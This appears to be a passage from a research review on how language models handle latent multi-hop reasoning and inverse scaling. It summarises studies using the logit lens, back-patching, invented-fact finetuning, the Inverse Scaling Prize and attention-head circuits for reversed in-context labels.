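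Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested each step separately in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 questions. For the first step, they used the logit lens at the end of the singer's description to measure the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", and checked whether it was higher than when the prompt named a different song or a different relation to the song. For the second step, they changed the internal vector slightly in the direction that made "Stevie Wonder" more probable. If the model uses the bridge, its answer should become more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

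The table gives the share of questions with the expected change, at the layer where that share was highest. Chance is 0.5.

| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, compared with another song | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First step, compared with another relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second step | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The larger model was better at the first step, identifying the bridge, but no better at the second, using it. This fits with Press and colleagues' earlier finding that answers to single-step questions improve faster with size than answers to questions that combine several steps. These results are averages, and they varied widely by type of question. For example, the evidence for the second step was strong at every size for questions about the president of the country with a given anthem. The test is also designed to detect one particular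 route to the answer, so it may miss others.

One explanation is that the model identifies the bridge too late, after the layers that could have recalled the second fact. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested this with back-patching, a form of activation patching within a single model. The experimenter records the vector at one position in a late layer, runs the same prompt again and inserts the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The model then processes that vector with layers it had already passed.

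Back-patching corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. This suggests that many models had the necessary information but ran out of suitable layers. But the experiment tried many pairs of layers and seems to count a success with any of them, so some corrections could be luck. Models with more layers also get more attempts, which makes it hard to compare sizes. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions this explanation's assumption that the first step always happens in an earlier layer than the second.

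Newer models do much better. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested recent models in 2026 with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent correctly, and the newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Adding a third step cut Gemini's success rate by less than half and Opus 4's by more than three quarters. These companies do not disclose the sizes of their models, so the results cannot show whether size is responsible.

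### Shortcuts, stored facts and depth

A model can answer correctly without combining two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, because her name and that country often appear together. The researchers therefore removed questions where the first entity and the answer might have occurred together in training. A model is less likely to guess the answer to the Tesla question this way, because few texts would mention him alongside radon.

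Invented facts rule out such shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models finetuned on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could combine an invented fact with a real one but failed to combine two invented facts. The models were therefore capable of two steps, so something about how they had learned the invented facts must have prevented them from combining two of them.

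Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions, perhaps because the layers that handle each step need their own copy. They compared how many facts models of different sizes could store. The results fit two copies when models had to answer immediately and one copy when they could write out the steps. If this is right, two-step questions use up capacity faster than single facts do, which would favour larger models. Very small models could also get stuck memorising each answer separately. But probes of the models' internal vectors found no evidence of the second copy.

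A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and could give the friend's birthday when the friend was named. But they almost always failed to give the birthday when asked only for that of "the person's friend" if they had not been trained to combine facts about that person.

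A likely reason is that the model's vector for the bridge does not resemble the vector for the name. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested ways of inserting new facts into models. With three of them, models correctly answered 36 to 45 per cent of the two-step questions when the vector at the bridge resembled the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14 to 24 per cent otherwise. A method designed to make the bridge recognisable did better the more strongly it was applied, which makes a causal link more plausible.

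*Physics of Language Models* reports an experiment that put the facts in the prompt, so models didn't need to have them stored. The models had to follow a link between two people to find a birth year, and random guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. Every type of model stayed within 5 percentage points of that, except transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50 per cent. Most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came before the question. Models therefore find it hard to follow even a link they have just read, so a shortage of stored facts can't be the only problem.

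Depth is the other obvious candidate, because each step needs some layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), transformers with 2 to 5 layers needed more layers as the number of steps grew, in line with the paper's theoretical result. The training data a 12-layer model needed to succeed also grew, to 5 times as much for three steps as for two, and 20 times as much for four.

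More layers alone probably do not explain the recent improvement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing out intermediate steps. Among models with published parameters, this length closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The strongest results come from models whose architecture is secret, so greater depth could still have contributed to them.

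### Tasks on which larger models do worse

On some tasks, larger models get lower scores, which researchers call inverse scaling. The best-known collection comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered money for tasks with this property. McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, analysed 11 datasets from the contest, together with examples from earlier research. They propose four causes:

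- The model repeats a memorised sequence instead of following the prompt. For example, it might give the usual ending of a proverb when asked for a different one.
- It imitates an undesirable pattern in its training text, such as a common error in reasoning.
- It does an easier task contained in the real one, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing.
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

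Hindsight neglect, as *Agentic Large Language Models* describes it, belongs to the last group. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. Suppose Kim has a 90 per cent chance of losing $20 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $30. She takes the bet and wins. The right answer is still that the bet was not worth taking, because the expected result was 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 20, a loss of $15.

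The prompt first gives several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so judging bets by their expected result or by what happened gives the same answers. In the test questions, the two rules always disagree. A model that learned nothing from the examples would score about 50 per cent, and one that learned to judge by outcomes would score near zero. A larger model can therefore do worse because, like the models that followed reversed labels, it is better at finding patterns.

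Several of these declines did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that scores on 6 of the 11 tasks rose again in sufficiently large models. This would happen if medium-sized models could do the easier task but only the largest could recognise the real one. With one worked example in the prompt, all 11 trends became U-shaped or flat, and many of the U-shaped ones became steady improvements when the models also wrote out their reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues also mention scores that rise at first and then fall. A decline across a few model sizes therefore does not reliably predict how the next size up will score.

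*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea of inverse scaling from model size to reasoning time. It presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer, even though their number of parameters stays the same.

The prize cannot show how common declines are, because entrants looked for tasks on which larger models did worse and the organisers rewarded them for finding some. Entrants could have found the same 11 datasets whether declines are very rare or widespread. Picking tasks by their decline also makes some reversal likely, because chance will have exaggerated some of the declines.

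Estimating how often larger models do worse requires questions that were not chosen to show the effect. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) searched existing benchmarks and found that larger models did worse on between 3.9 and 11.3 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark, or 115 questions in total. The paper reports a very large effect of 1.34 standard deviations, but that figure appears to come from the same answers that identified the questions, and this circular analysis would exaggerate it. The percentages may also include declines due to chance. Zhong and colleagues corrected for training noise in their BERT experiments and found that the larger model did worse on at least 1 to 4 per cent of examples. As the 2026 paper's title indicates, limiting the length of answers also reversed the ranking of the models, so some of the declines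 may come from how larger models write their answers.

### Which contrasts researchers have traced inside the models

Tasks with reversed labels have the most detailed explanation of what happens inside the model. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared models' predictions at each layer when they were given examples with correct or incorrect labels. The predictions were similar in early layers but diverged sharply at a certain layer, after which the incorrect examples lowered accuracy more and more. The researchers also found attention heads in late layers that copied false labels from the examples, and removing these heads reduced the drop in accuracy.

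Gao and Gao also describe "reader" heads in the circuit. These resemble induction heads, but they attend to examples of the same class as the new sentence instead of an identical token, then copy the labels of those examples. In the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, Gao and Gao changed the class of one example and inserted only the resulting outputs of twenty reader heads into the original run. This moved the answer about 60 per cent as far as changing the example itself did. Other heads act as "brakes", and removing some of them strengthens the influence of word meaning.

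Gao and Gao use these brakes to explain the difference between model sizes. They removed heads one at a time and added up how much each had been holding back word meaning. The total rose from 1.7 at 0.6 billion parameters to 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0 in the three larger models, and the tendency to follow swapped labels rose with it. But the total effect of the readers also rose with each increase in size, from 2.1 to 5.9, so it is impossible to tell from four models which change matters more. Some of the brakes may also be chance results. The search covered 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones, so even if no head had any effect, about 7 heads in each smaller model and 16 in each larger one would pass the test for a brake. A better test would remove all the brakes from the largest model at once and check whether it goes back to following word meaning.

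The internal evidence is much weaker for false rules. Li and colleagues replaced the activity of 50 late-layer neurons with the activity those neurons had on a prompt without examples. This shifted the model towards the true answer by only 0.07 on their scale. They tested only one size of model.

Work on two-step questions has shown more about where the process fails than about which components are responsible. Back-patching changes the answers, so the layer at which the bridge entity becomes available matters. The main comparison between sizes, in which only the first step improved, covers three models and is not supported by a circuit analysis.

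The declines in the Inverse Scaling Prize still lack a mechanistic explanation. Researchers proposed four causes after studying the datasets and other published examples, but these predict what a model will answer without identifying the attention heads or neurons involved. Hindsight neglect would be a good task to investigate first, because researchers could change the examples so that only one of the two rules fits, then compare a small and a large model's internal activity before and after the change.
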